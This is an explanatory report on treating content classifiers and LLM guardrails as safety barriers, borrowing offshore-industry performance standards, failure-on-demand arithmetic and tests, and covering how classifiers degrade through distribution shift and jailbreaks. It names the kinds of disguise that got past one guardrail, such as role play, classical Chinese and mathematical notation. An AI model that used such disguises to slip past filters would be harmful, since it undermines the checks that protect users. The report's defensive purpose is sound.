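# Performance standards and verification testing for learned classifiers used as safety barriers

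## What is a safety barrier, and when is a classifier one?

A safety barrier is a measure with a defined role in detecting, stopping or limiting an accident sequence. Offshore platforms and chemical plants have many, including gas detectors, shutdown valves, firewater pumps, and the control room operator who has to release pressure by hand when a pipe leaks. Since the 1990s, regulators and companies in these industries have developed a routine for managing barriers. Each barrier has an owner responsible for it, a written performance standard with verifiable requirements, and periodic tests to check whether it still meets them.

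A learned classifier is a model trained on examples to sort inputs into classes, here usually harmful and harmless. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and developers of large language models use them as guardrails that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The job resembles a gas detector's, since nearly everything that passes is harmless and the rare exception requires a response. Unlike methane, however, harmful messages change with language, fashion and people's attempts to get past the filter. The vendor may also replace the classifier itself from one month to the next. How far the offshore routine works despite these changes depends first on what counts as a barrier.

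### Functions, elements and requirements

The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA, now called Havtil) explains the terms clearly in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum on the barrier section of Norway's offshore regulations. A company first designs its plant so that failures and hazards rarely arise, which PSA calls a safe and robust solution. The company then adds barriers in case something still goes wrong.

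A barrier function is what a barrier should do. One of PSA's examples is reducing explosion risk, which breaks down into smaller functions such as detecting a gas leak, isolating the leaking section and lowering the pressure inside it. Barrier elements carry out these functions. The elements for lowering the pressure include push buttons, control logic and valves (technical), the control room operator (organisational) and the operator's actions (operational). PSA summarises the whole arrangement as "Who does what with which equipment".

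Each barrier element needs verifiable performance requirements. In PSA's example of security cameras, the cameras must identify a person moving at a given speed through a defined zone, even at night or in fog or rain. The guards at the screens must verify an alarm and, where relevant, notify the police within two minutes. Darkness, fog and rain are performance-influencing factors, which are not part of the barrier but affect whether its elements work. Fatigue, maintenance and staffing are also such factors. In its guidance to the regulations, Havtil lists capacity, reliability and robustness among the properties that requirements can cover, and asks that no single fault should disable several important barriers at once.

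PSA objects to the common industry habit of calling anything that may help prevent an incident a barrier, because this makes it hard to define verifiable requirements. It counts an operator who follows a written procedure as a barrier element, but treats the procedure itself as only a useful aid. By the same reasoning, an AI company's usage policy is not a barrier. Training that makes a language model less likely to give harmful answers belongs with the safe and robust solution, while a classifier that stops harmful answers the model still produces is a candidate for a barrier element.

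Engineers often draw barriers on a bow-tie diagram, whose parts are described in *Using our bowtie risk analysis*, from Australia's aviation safety regulator, CASA. The knot in the middle is the top event, the moment when people lose control of the hazard. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and the possible consequences are on the right. Preventive barriers sit between the threats and the knot, and recovery barriers sit between the knot and the consequences. If the top event is a language model writing out instructions for a weapon, a guardrail on users' prompts is a preventive barrier and a guardrail on the model's answers is a recovery barrier.

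### What Piper Alpha changed

The insistence on checking barriers comes partly from the loss of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. Explosions and fire destroyed it on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. The platform had an extensive fire protection system, but Macleod and Richardson recount in *Piper Alpha* that the crew switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual start when divers were in the sea, for fear that the intakes would pull a diver in. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. On the night of the disaster, smoke and flames kept everyone away from the local controls, and none of the platform's own water reached the fires. They argue that water might have cooled the pipework enough to prevent or delay the rupture of the first gas line, but add that the nozzles often blocked with scale and that nobody knows how well the system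 would have worked.

A public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to new regulations in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, summarised them in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Operators had to submit a safety case for each installation, a document demonstrating that they had adequate systems for managing safety and were reducing the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After November 1995 no installation could lawfully operate until HSE had accepted its safety case. The regulations also introduced the "safety-critical element", a part of an installation whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. Richardson and Bowker's *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide* quotes the legal definition,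 which expressly includes computer programs, so the British regime has covered software from the start.

HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* describes how verification by an "independent and competent person" replaced the Certificate of Fitness in 1996. The amending text, *Modification of the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, requires a written scheme for such people to examine the safety-critical elements, and test them where appropriate, to ensure that the elements are suitable and "remain in good repair and condition". The same wording remains in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. It suits equipment that physically deteriorates, such as a pump, better than a file of model weights.

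The safety benefit of verification is uncertain, despite its long use. Researchers who tried, for HSE, to compare it with the old certificates found too little cost data and could not separate its effects from other influences, so they relied on interviews. A separate HSE review, between 2004 and 2007, concluded that verification was not delivering the benefits that stakeholders expected. Richardson and Bowker, consultants who draft performance standards for operators, found companies that had kept using their design-stage standards unchanged during operation, in at least one case for several years, and offshore installations where the standards were hard to obtain.

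### How a classifier decides, and how it errs

A classifier typically gives each input a score, for example a number between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags any input that scores above it. The system may then block the flagged input, hold it for a human reviewer or only log it, and this choice is separate from the choice of threshold.

Google's machine learning course uses a spam filter to illustrate the four possible outcomes. The filter can catch spam, miss it, pass a legitimate email, or wrongly send one to the spam folder. The table below shows the same outcomes for harmful messages, using invented numbers. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 90 of those and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

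| Invented example | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Let through | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Machine learning engineers more often quote recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, even though the classifier flags just 1% of harmless items.

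The reason is the low prevalence. If 1,000 of the 100,000 messages were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 48%. Precision measured on one platform or in one month is therefore a poor guide to precision on another platform or in another month. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even more misleading. It is 99.0% in the example, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9% while missing every harmful message. Google advises against using accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

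Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operator raises it until the classifier flags only 100 harmless messages but catches only 70 harmful ones. Precision rises to 41%, but the miss rate triples to 30%. The better setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. For a barrier, the miss rate must take priority, because a miss is the event the barrier exists to prevent. False alarms still affect safety because they use up reviewers' time and annoy legitimate users, and people may disable a barrier whose side effects trouble them, as they did with the automatic start of the fire pumps on Piper Alpha.

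### The miss rate as a probability of failure on demand

Safety engineers express the same idea as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a barrier does not work on a demand, meaning an occasion when it is needed. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare, where a demand occurs when the pressure reaches a set point and an automatic valve has to open. For a classifier, a demand is the arrival of a harmful item, so the miss rate takes the place of the PFD. False alarms do not count towards the miss rate, and process engineers likewise count spurious trips separately from the PFD.

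A PFD means little without the number of demands. When one barrier stands alone, the rate of dangerous events is

$$\text{hazard rate} = \text{demand rate} \times \text{PFD}$$

A valve with a PFD of 0.1 and one demand a year fails to act about once in ten years. If the 100,000 messages in the invented example are one day's traffic, the classifier faces 36,500 demands a year, and a PFD of 0.1 lets 3,650 harmful messages through. In the flare example, which also has a mechanical backup, Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that the valve's permitted PFD falls from 0.005 at two demands a year to 0.0005 at twenty. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such functions, recommends PFD where demands come no more than once a year. Almost any content filter faces demands far more often than that, and above once a year the standard also allows a probability of failure per hour, without guidance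 on which measure to choose.

The two quantities also differ in where the failures come from. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the average PFD over the interval τ between regular tests:

$$\text{PFD}_{avg} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \text{PFD}(t)\,dt$$

The formula fits equipment that breaks and stays broken. A seized valve can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or needs it, so the chance that it has already failed grows with the time since the last test. If hidden failures occur at a constant low rate λ, the average PFD is roughly λτ/2, so halving the test interval τ halves the PFD.

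A classifier does not seize. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained model which no longer learns gives the same answer to the same input every time. Its errors are systematic, and chance enters only through which inputs happen to arrive. Pai accordingly defines the model's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

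Here Pr(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and the indicator 1_f(x) equals 1 if the model f gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. Restricted to harmful inputs, the sum is the miss rate. It depends on the traffic as well as the classifier, so if senders shift towards inputs that the model gets wrong, the PFD rises even if the model is unchanged.

Pai's worked case also shows why an element's miss rate can differ from the PFD of the barrier around it. An aircraft braking system, which Pai describes as a preventative safety barrier, uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The network processes twelve images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least six produce a detection. The network can therefore miss up to 12% of individual images and still meet the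 target, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. This calculation assumes that the twelve results are independent, which is optimistic because the images show the same sign and can share conditions such as fog. A filter that checks each message only once has no further chances to correct a miss, so its miss rate contributes directly to the barrier's PFD.

### Three roles for AI, and the one at issue

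*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), by three safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, distinguishes three roles for AI in barrier management. An AI application can itself be a technical barrier element, which intervenes in an accident scenario, for instance by shutting down equipment. It can influence other technical elements, for instance by combining data from across a plant to detect their deterioration. It can also influence operators' tasks, for example by diagnosing the state of the plant during a flood of alarms. In the second and third roles, the model is a performance-influencing factor, and other equipment or a person still performs the barrier function. This report concerns the first role, because there a miss by the model is a failure of the barrier element itself.

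Anthropic's constitutional classifiers serve as part of a safety barrier. They block help with making biological and similar weapons while a conversation is under way, and Anthropic introduced them with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service only classify text, so they become part of a barrier only when a developer connects their output to an action.

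Many moderation systems pass flags to human reviewers. The classifier then resembles the security camera in PSA's example and the reviewer resembles the guard, and both need requirements. Ringstad and colleagues criticise current work on AI risk for testing models in isolation from the routines they have to fit into, and for relying on the human operator as the last barrier on the assumption that effective oversight is possible. Even a classifier with a 1% miss rate will not prevent harm if reviewers read its flags too late to act on them.

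## What should a classifier's performance standard say?

The company that operates an offshore platform writes the performance standards for its own barriers. *Control measures and performance standards* (2025), a guidance note from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, explains that Australian law defines them as standards "established by the operator". A company that runs a classifier likewise has to choose the limits itself, because it knows its traffic and how many reviewers it employs.

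### The five criteria

The Energy Institute's *Guidelines for management of safety critical elements (SCEs)* (2020) uses five criteria for a performance standard: functionality, availability, reliability, survivability, and interactions and dependencies. Engineers abbreviate these as FARSI.

Functionality is what the element must do. For a firewater system, NOPSEMA suggests specifying the quantity of water, the delivery rate per square metre and the time between the start of a fire and the arrival of water. Availability is the share of time the element is able to work. A pump that is ready for 8,585 of the 8,760 hours in a year has an availability of 98%. Reliability is the probability that the element will keep working for a stated period. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) gives the example of firewater pumps that must have less than a 2%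 chance of failing during 18 hours of continuous running. Faster repairs improve a pump's availability but not its reliability, because the pump still breaks down just as often.

Survivability is whether the element still works once an accident has begun. For example, a shutdown valve might have to withstand a jet of burning gas for 15 minutes. Interactions and dependencies are the other systems that the element affects or needs. NOPSEMA warns operators against counting two controls as separate when a single fault can disable both.

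The criteria overlap. Richardson and Bowker define reliability as the probability that an element performs on demand, which is one minus the PFD. Hauge and Øien list the PFD under availability, but they do not think the classification matters much as long as the standard includes every relevant requirement.

Norwegian practice sorts the same requirements into three groups: functionality, which includes capacity and effectiveness; integrity, which combines availability with reliability; and robustness. For PSA, robustness means surviving the accident and also coping with situations "somewhat different from the intended circumstances". That second meaning suits classifiers well, because their usual problem is traffic that differs slightly from the test data. The Norwegian grouping has no heading for dependencies, although PSA wants each standard to clarify how a barrier connects with others.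 Classifiers often share data and base models with the systems around them, so the five criteria are the safer checklist, with survivability interpreted to include robustness.

### Design standards and operational standards

Richardson and Bowker use a firewater pump to explain why a barrier needs separate standards for design and operation. The design standard specifies the pump's flow and discharge pressure, the engineering codes it must follow and the protection around it. The operational standard assumes those design figures are correct and specifies how the company will confirm, year after year, that the pump still delivers that flow and pressure.

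For a classifier, the design standard would record why the company chose a particular miss rate, which data the developers used, and which kinds of message they never meant the classifier to handle. The operational standard would contain the current limits and the regular tests.

Taking the design figures as correct is riskier for a classifier than for a pump. A pump that can fight the largest fire on a platform remains big enough until somebody modifies the plant. A classifier's limits depend on how many harmful messages arrive and what they look like, and both can change without the company changing anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts a 10% miss rate because it expects 40 harmful messages a day and can tolerate four getting through. If the number of harmful messages triples, 12 get through even though the classifier still passes its test. The operational standard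 should therefore list the main design assumptions and the values at which the owner must reconsider the limits, which in this example could be 60 harmful messages a day.

### Translating the criteria

NOPSEMA recommends starting with the aim. The aim of a gas detection system could be to detect any gas, or only gas above the lowest concentration that can explode. The operator must also decide whether the standard applies to one detector or to the whole system. A classifier's owner must make the same two decisions. "Detect messages about violence" would include news reports and film reviews, while "detect threats against a real person" is narrower. The standard could apply to the classifier alone or to the classifier together with its reviewers, and standards for both may be necessary.

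NOPSEMA also tells operators to extract measurable requirements from the industry codes that apply, rather than simply list the codes. In one of its examples, a code on pressure relief becomes a target of reducing the pressure to 6.5 bar within 12 minutes. By the same logic, "follows the vendor's recommendations" is not a usable requirement for a classifier, because no test could show that the classifier had failed to meet it.

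The example in the rest of this section is an invented online community whose members send 1,000,000 messages a day. Of these, 800 are attempted fraud, 160 are threats of violence and 40 are attempts by adults to groom children. The classifier scores each message before delivery and holds the flagged ones for human reviewers, who can handle 2,500 a day.

**Functionality** becomes a miss rate for each category of harm, at a fixed false-alarm rate and within a response time. The false-alarm rate must be fixed because any classifier can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything. In the invented community, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false flags a day. Reviewers can handle these along with the roughly 900 correct flags. At 0.2%, the total would be about 2,900, and a backlog would grow every day. The response time must be short enough for flags to arrive before delivery.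 Similarly, the gas detector in one of Hauge and Øien's examples must respond within four seconds.

**Availability** becomes the share of traffic that the classifier actually screens. Uptime is a poor substitute. A classifier that is down for 1% of the hours in a month will miss about 3% of the messages if those hours have three times the average traffic. It can also be running perfectly while messages go around it, for example because they are too long, contain only an image or come from a new feature that nobody connected to the filter. If *a* is the share of harmful messages that reach the classifier and *m* is its miss rate on those messages, the barrier's overall miss rate is

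$$1 - a(1 - m)$$

If *a* is 98%, as it is for the pump, and *m* is 10%, the overall rate is 11.8%. A test that feeds messages directly into the classifier measures only *m*.

The standard should also specify what happens when the classifier does not respond. Offshore engineers design equipment to fail in the safe direction, so a blowdown valve, which releases pressure, opens when it loses power or its control signal. In software, a filter that "fails open" lets messages pass unscreened, which is the unsafe direction. A filter that fails safely holds messages until it recovers, which delays everyone's conversations.

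**Reliability**, for a classifier, means that the miss rate stays stable over time. The standard should limit how far the miss rate may rise above its level when the company accepted the classifier. Mean time between failures, the usual measure for a pump, does not suit a classifier because the miss rate changes with the mix of messages.

For a filter, **survivability** means performance during surges and attacks, when unusual traffic is most likely. Hauge and Øien observe that engineers verify many survivability requirements during design and may not return to them until somebody modifies the equipment. That is reasonable for a fire wall, but people trying to get past a filter learn from their attempts, so an attack test from the design phase goes out of date.

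Under **dependencies**, the standard should list the training data, base models and infrastructure that the classifier shares with other barriers. If two filters come from the same base model, the same disguised message may get past both, which would be a common-cause failure.

### An invented standard

The table below is an invented operational standard for the community's classifier. Every number in it is invented, including the test intervals.

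| Requirement | Limit | Evidence | Test | Owner | Action on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: catch harmful messages | Miss rate of 10% for grooming, 15% for threats, 20% for fraud | Misses, sample size, and versions of model, threshold and policy | Monthly, on 400 newly labelled messages per category | Barrier owner | Lower the threshold if reviewers can cope. For grooming, also hold every first message from an adult to a child |
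| Functionality: spare harmless messages | False-alarm rate of 0.1% at the same threshold | Reviewers' decisions | Daily count of flags that reviewers reject | Review manager | Add reviewers. Raise the threshold only with the barrier owner's consent |
| Functionality: decide in time | 99.9% of scores within one second | System logs | Continuous timing | Platform engineer | Hold messages without a score |
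| Functionality: review in time | 95% of held messages within 30 minutes | Review logs | Continuous timing | Review manager | Call in reviewers and keep the messages on hold |
| Availability: screen the traffic | 99.5% of messages each day, 99% in any hour | Delivery and classifier logs | Hourly comparison of the two logs | Platform engineer | Hold unscreened messages. After one hour, close the affected feature |
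| Reliability: remain stable | No category more than 4 percentage points above its acceptance result in two successive tests | Trend of monthly results | Monthly comparison | Barrier owner | Test weekly until the cause is clear |
| Survivability: cope with surges | All limits above, at three times normal peak traffic | Load-test report | Quarterly, with harmful test messages in the traffic | Platform engineer | Cap the number of messages per user |
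| Survivability: withstand attacks | Miss rate of 25% on disguised harmful messages | The disguises that worked | Quarterly, by testers from outside the classifier team | Head of security testing | Add a temporary rule against the disguise and test again |
| Dependencies: know the shared parts | No unlisted data, base model or infrastructure in common with another barrier | Dependency list | Review at every change | Barrier owner | Count the two barriers as one |

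The miss-rate limits need a rule for handling chance. If the classifier misses 40 of the 400 grooming messages in a test, the measured rate is exactly 10%, but the true rate could easily be 12%. The company could require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, rather than the measured rate, to be below the limit. The classifier would then pass with at most 28 misses, a measured rate of 7%. The standard has to specify the rule before anyone sees a result, or the owner will be tempted to choose the one that gives a pass.

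The table puts each requirement next to its test, as Richardson and Bowker recommend. They found companies whose verification work had no visible connection with what the barrier had to do. They would probably object to the last column, because they discourage putting decisions about impairments in the standard, where such decisions add clutter and can cover only a few situations. As a compromise, the column gives only the first action and leaves the detailed procedure to another document.

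### What counts as a breach, and who acts

A barrier is impaired when it can no longer meet its performance standard. The regulator NOPSEMA explains in *Damage, loss or removal of a technical or other control measure* (2025) that an operator must report a control that has been damaged, removed or otherwise impaired if it cannot meet its standard as a result and the standard does not explicitly allow for the problem.

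Under the last condition, whether a failure must be reported depends on how the standard is worded. Suppose a platform has two firewater pumps, each able to supply all the water required, and the standard requires both to be available at all times. If one fails to start in its weekly test, the operator must report it, even though the other pump would be enough. Taking one out for planned maintenance is not a breach if the standard describes and justifies that exception, including the maximum time allowed. Similarly, the operator need not report one failed gas detector in a fire zone if the standard explains that the system can do without it; otherwise, the failure is a breach.

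Among NOPSEMA's examples, the closest match for a miss rate is a shutdown valve that leaks slightly when closed. Engineers calculate the largest leak that keeps the process safe, and the operator must report anything above it. A classifier also always misses some messages, so a single miss does not breach the standard, though the company may still have to deal with the resulting harm. Setting a limit on the miss rate allows a classifier to pass or fail even though some misses are unavoidable. Exceptions need the same care as they do for the pumps. The community might allow the classifier to be offline for 20 minutes during an update, provided that it holds all messages during that time.

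After a breach, somebody has to decide whether the service can continue. NOPSEMA's *Operational Risk Assessment* advises operators to consider stopping activities when controls do not meet their standards. It also advises them to have a system for assessing the risk and adding temporary controls until the original ones are working again. Hauge and Øien suggest questions for this assessment, including how long the repair will take, whether the trend is getting better or worse, and whether the impairment violates an assumption in the risk analysis.

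PSA insists that compensating measures must reduce the risk that the impaired barrier was supposed to control. If the classifier has started to miss grooming messages, watching its flags more closely is therefore not enough, because the missed messages have no flags. Lowering the threshold may help, but only if the missed messages score just below it and the reviewers can keep up. Holding every first message from an adult to a child works without the classifier, although it is slow and unpopular.

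PSA also warns about split ownership. In its example, one department owns a valve, another owns the valve's instruments and a third owns the pipeline, so nobody has an overview of the barrier. Responsibility for a classifier can be split just as easily among the team that trains the model, the engineers who run it, the people who write the content policy and the managers of the reviewers. The invented standard therefore gives individual requirements to different people but makes one barrier owner responsible for the whole barrier.

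To meet that responsibility, the barrier owner must have the authority to change the threshold, order the platform to hold messages, call in reviewers, return to an earlier version of the model and refuse an update. The owner must also be able to close a feature when no compensating measure is good enough, without first having to persuade the manager whose targets depend on it. Richardson and Bowker note that an impaired safety-critical element can occasionally require shutting down a whole installation and evacuating some of its crew, and this is a bigger step than closing a messaging feature for an evening.

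Owners also need to know about every bypass. In Hauge and Øien's summary of duties, control room operators keep a continuous log of inhibited or overridden safety functions. For a classifier, the equivalent entries would include accounts exempt from screening, categories switched off, and thresholds raised temporarily and never restored.

### What translates badly

The hardest term to translate is "harmful". Whether a message is a threat depends on a written policy and on how people interpret it, unlike the concentration at which methane explodes. Suppose the invented classifier misses 16 of the 160 threats a day, or 10%. The company then extends its policy to veiled threats, which makes another 40 messages a day count as threats, and the classifier catches 10 of them. It now misses 46 of 200, or 23%, and breaches the 15% limit, even though neither the model nor the messages have changed.

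Narrowing the policy can lower the measured miss rate without making anyone safer. Each report of a result must therefore include the policy version, and when the policy changes, people must relabel the test messages before comparing the new miss rate with the old one. Careful reviewers will disagree about some messages even under a fixed policy, so the standard must also specify whose judgement counts.

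A second problem is that an average can hide poor performance in one category. Suppose the classifier misses 64 of the 800 fraud messages, 16 of the 160 threats and 20 of the 40 grooming messages. It has missed half of the grooming messages, the rarest category and arguably the worst, yet its overall miss rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, which looks acceptable. Separate limits for each category solve this, but they require enough labelled examples of the rare categories, and the average within a category can still hide poor performance in one language.

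### The United Kingdom's minimum standards

In 2026 the United Kingdom produced an official standard for tools of this kind. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order an online service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). To be accredited, a tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom published its draft of these standards in May, in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). Following Ofcom's advice, the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September.

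The draft groups 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The developer answers questions about each objective, and an assessor gives 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations and none for missing or misleading evidence. An objective's score is the percentage of possible points earned. A tool needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each principle and 60 overall. The overall minimum is redundant because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, so it cannot fall below 60 if each of them reaches 60.

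The draft sets no maximum miss rate, despite its title. It requires developers to evaluate the false-alarm rate and lets them choose "other appropriate performance metrics". The results must show that the tool can detect the content and is suitable for its intended environment, but the score measures the quality of the evidence, so two tools with very different miss rates could both gain accreditation. If the performance objective had five questions, a developer could pass it with excellent answers to four and no answer to the fifth.

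In its earlier consultation, Ofcom described a more direct check in which testing on data was central, and discussed how to find test material that developers had not already used. It eventually backed the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An outside assessor still judges the evidence, but the developer can supply all of it. Offshore verification can go further because the independent person may watch the performance test.

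Much of the invented table has a counterpart in Ofcom's draft. The draft's robustness objectives cover consistent performance over time, varying demands on capacity, and adversarial attacks, which correspond to reliability and survivability. Its maintainability objectives require developers to manage updates. However, the draft sets standards for accrediting a product that many services might use, so it resembles a design standard. It does not limit the share of a particular service's traffic that goes unscreened, name a barrier owner, or specify what to do when the miss rate rises on a given day. A service that deployed an accredited tool would still need its own operational standard.

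Ofcom's fairness principle requires developers to look for bias against groups of people and explain how the tool reaches its decisions. The five offshore criteria include no equivalent. Unlike a firewater pump, a classifier can discriminate. It can flag one group's harmless messages far more often than another's while keeping its overall false-alarm rate at 0.1%. Such a classifier could still meet the invented standard unless the company added a false-alarm limit for each group.

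## How do classifiers lose performance after deployment?

A classifier can meet its performance standard in January and fail it in June, even if nobody has changed the model. It still classifies any given message the same way, but the messages it receives have changed, or people would now label them differently.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give a formula that explains why. Let x be a message, y its correct label and f the classifier. The error rate is

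$$R = \int \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\; p(x,y)\; dx\, dy$$

The first factor is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, as in Pai's sum over inputs in the first section. The second factor, p(x,y), describes how often each message x arrives with correct label y, whereas in Pai's sum the correct answer to each input is fixed. The error rate can rise even if only p changes.

The joint distribution of messages x and labels y can be factored as P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y). P(y|x) is the probability that a given message counts as harmful, and P(x|y) describes what harmful and harmless messages look like. Three kinds of distribution shift follow, each of which changes one factor in a pair and leaves the other unchanged.

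### New kinds of message

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \neq P_{\text{old}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a company trains a filter on short chat messages and then adds a tool for writing stories. A threat against a real person is still a threat when it appears on page three of a story, but the filter may miss it because its training data included few stories. The change in inputs can also leave the filter's performance the same, or even improve it, if the new messages are easy to classify.

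*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes a shift towards inputs that were already present but rare from a shift to entirely new kinds of input. A filter's owner has some evidence about the first kind of shift but none about the second. For example, if 1% of the original test messages were stories, the old results contain at least a little information about how the filter handles stories. If the test included no stories, the owner can't use the old miss rate to estimate how many the filter will miss.

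### More harmful messages

In prior probability shift, the share of harmful messages changes, but harmful messages look the same as before:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \neq P_{\text{old}}(y), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{old}}(x \mid y)$$

Violent events can cause such changes overnight. *Hostility on Twitter in the Aftermath of Terror Attacks* (2024) analysed about 4.5 million tweets on migration and related topics from five European countries. Hostility rose by 10 percentage points at the time of major jihadist attacks and then gradually declined. When the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, recorded a 68% increase in online content classified as antisemitic.

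If the number of harmful messages in the first section's invented example rises by 68%, about 17 get past the classifier instead of 10, although the miss rate is still 10%. Precision rises from 8% to 13%, so an owner who watched only precision would think the barrier was working better.

### New rules and new meanings

In concept shift, the same message acquires a different correct label:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(x) = P_{\text{old}}(x)$$

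A classifier can lose performance when the company using it changes its rules. On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy. According to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), the new text expressly permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. A classifier trained on the old rules would keep flagging such posts, and those flags would now be false alarms.

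Classifiers also lose performance when language changes. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) list 19 words, including "snowflake", that have become insults while keeping their ordinary meaning. A classifier trained before the change will miss the insult. Blocking every use of the word would also block harmless text, such as weather reports.

The right remedy depends on which shift has occurred. New kinds of message require new labelled examples, while a surge in familiar harm may only require more reviewers. After a rule change, some old labels are wrong, and a company that adds new examples without correcting the old ones will train its classifier on contradictory labels. Shifts can also coincide. A war, for example, brings more hostile posts as well as new targets and slogans. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combinations were rare and, at the time, impossible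 to solve, but they are probably not rare in content moderation.

### Nine months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its safety training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. When a detector was trained on the first month of data and not updated afterwards, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

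A classifier's decline after deployment resembles the rising PFD of a valve between tests, but reinstalling the same model file doesn't restore performance the way replacing a seized valve with an identical new one does. Piet and colleagues instead retrained the detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%. They warn that the method works only while jailbreaks change gradually, since a detector that misses a completely new attack will also label it harmless for the next round of training.

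The exact rate of decline may not carry over to other services. The researchers sampled many of the jailbreaks from a public website according to users' votes, so the data partly reflect which jailbreaks were popular there. They also assumed that attackers were not deliberately adapting to evade the detector.

A classifier's performance can also decline when nobody has a reason to deceive it. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes one such classifier, which classified questions from the Stack Exchange forums. When trained only once, it gradually got worse over 52 weeks. Retraining every 13 weeks kept its performance much steadier.

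A classifier can lose performance even when the traffic as a whole does not look very different. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on earlier public comments and tested it on later ones. By tracking specific harms and the classifier's errors, they found risks that comparing the overall text did not reveal.

### Sangfor's guardrail

The Chinese security company Sangfor sells a guardrail for businesses that use language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the guardrail from 30 March 2026, when Sangfor deployed the first version studied, a small language model trained on about 200,000 examples in Chinese and English. From April to June, Sangfor identified 15 new types of threat that the guardrail had to learn to handle. The paper examines six of them, all found in live traffic.

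Three of the six were familiar harms in an unfamiliar form, namely classical Chinese, role play and mathematical notation. The other three looked like ordinary messages but dealt with subjects the training had not covered: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. Sangfor hears of such gaps mainly from customers, for instance when a bank notices gambling requests the guardrail has let through.

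The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100, higher is better) for the original version and the version after six updates, one per threat.

| Test set | Original version | After six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 |
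| Average of six general benchmarks | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The last row matters most for writing a performance standard. The general benchmarks are public test sets for safety filters, and the two versions scored within about three points of each other on all six. A company that relied on these benchmarks would have seen almost no difference between a guardrail that missed most false territorial claims and one that caught nearly all of them.

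### How to read an F1 score

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

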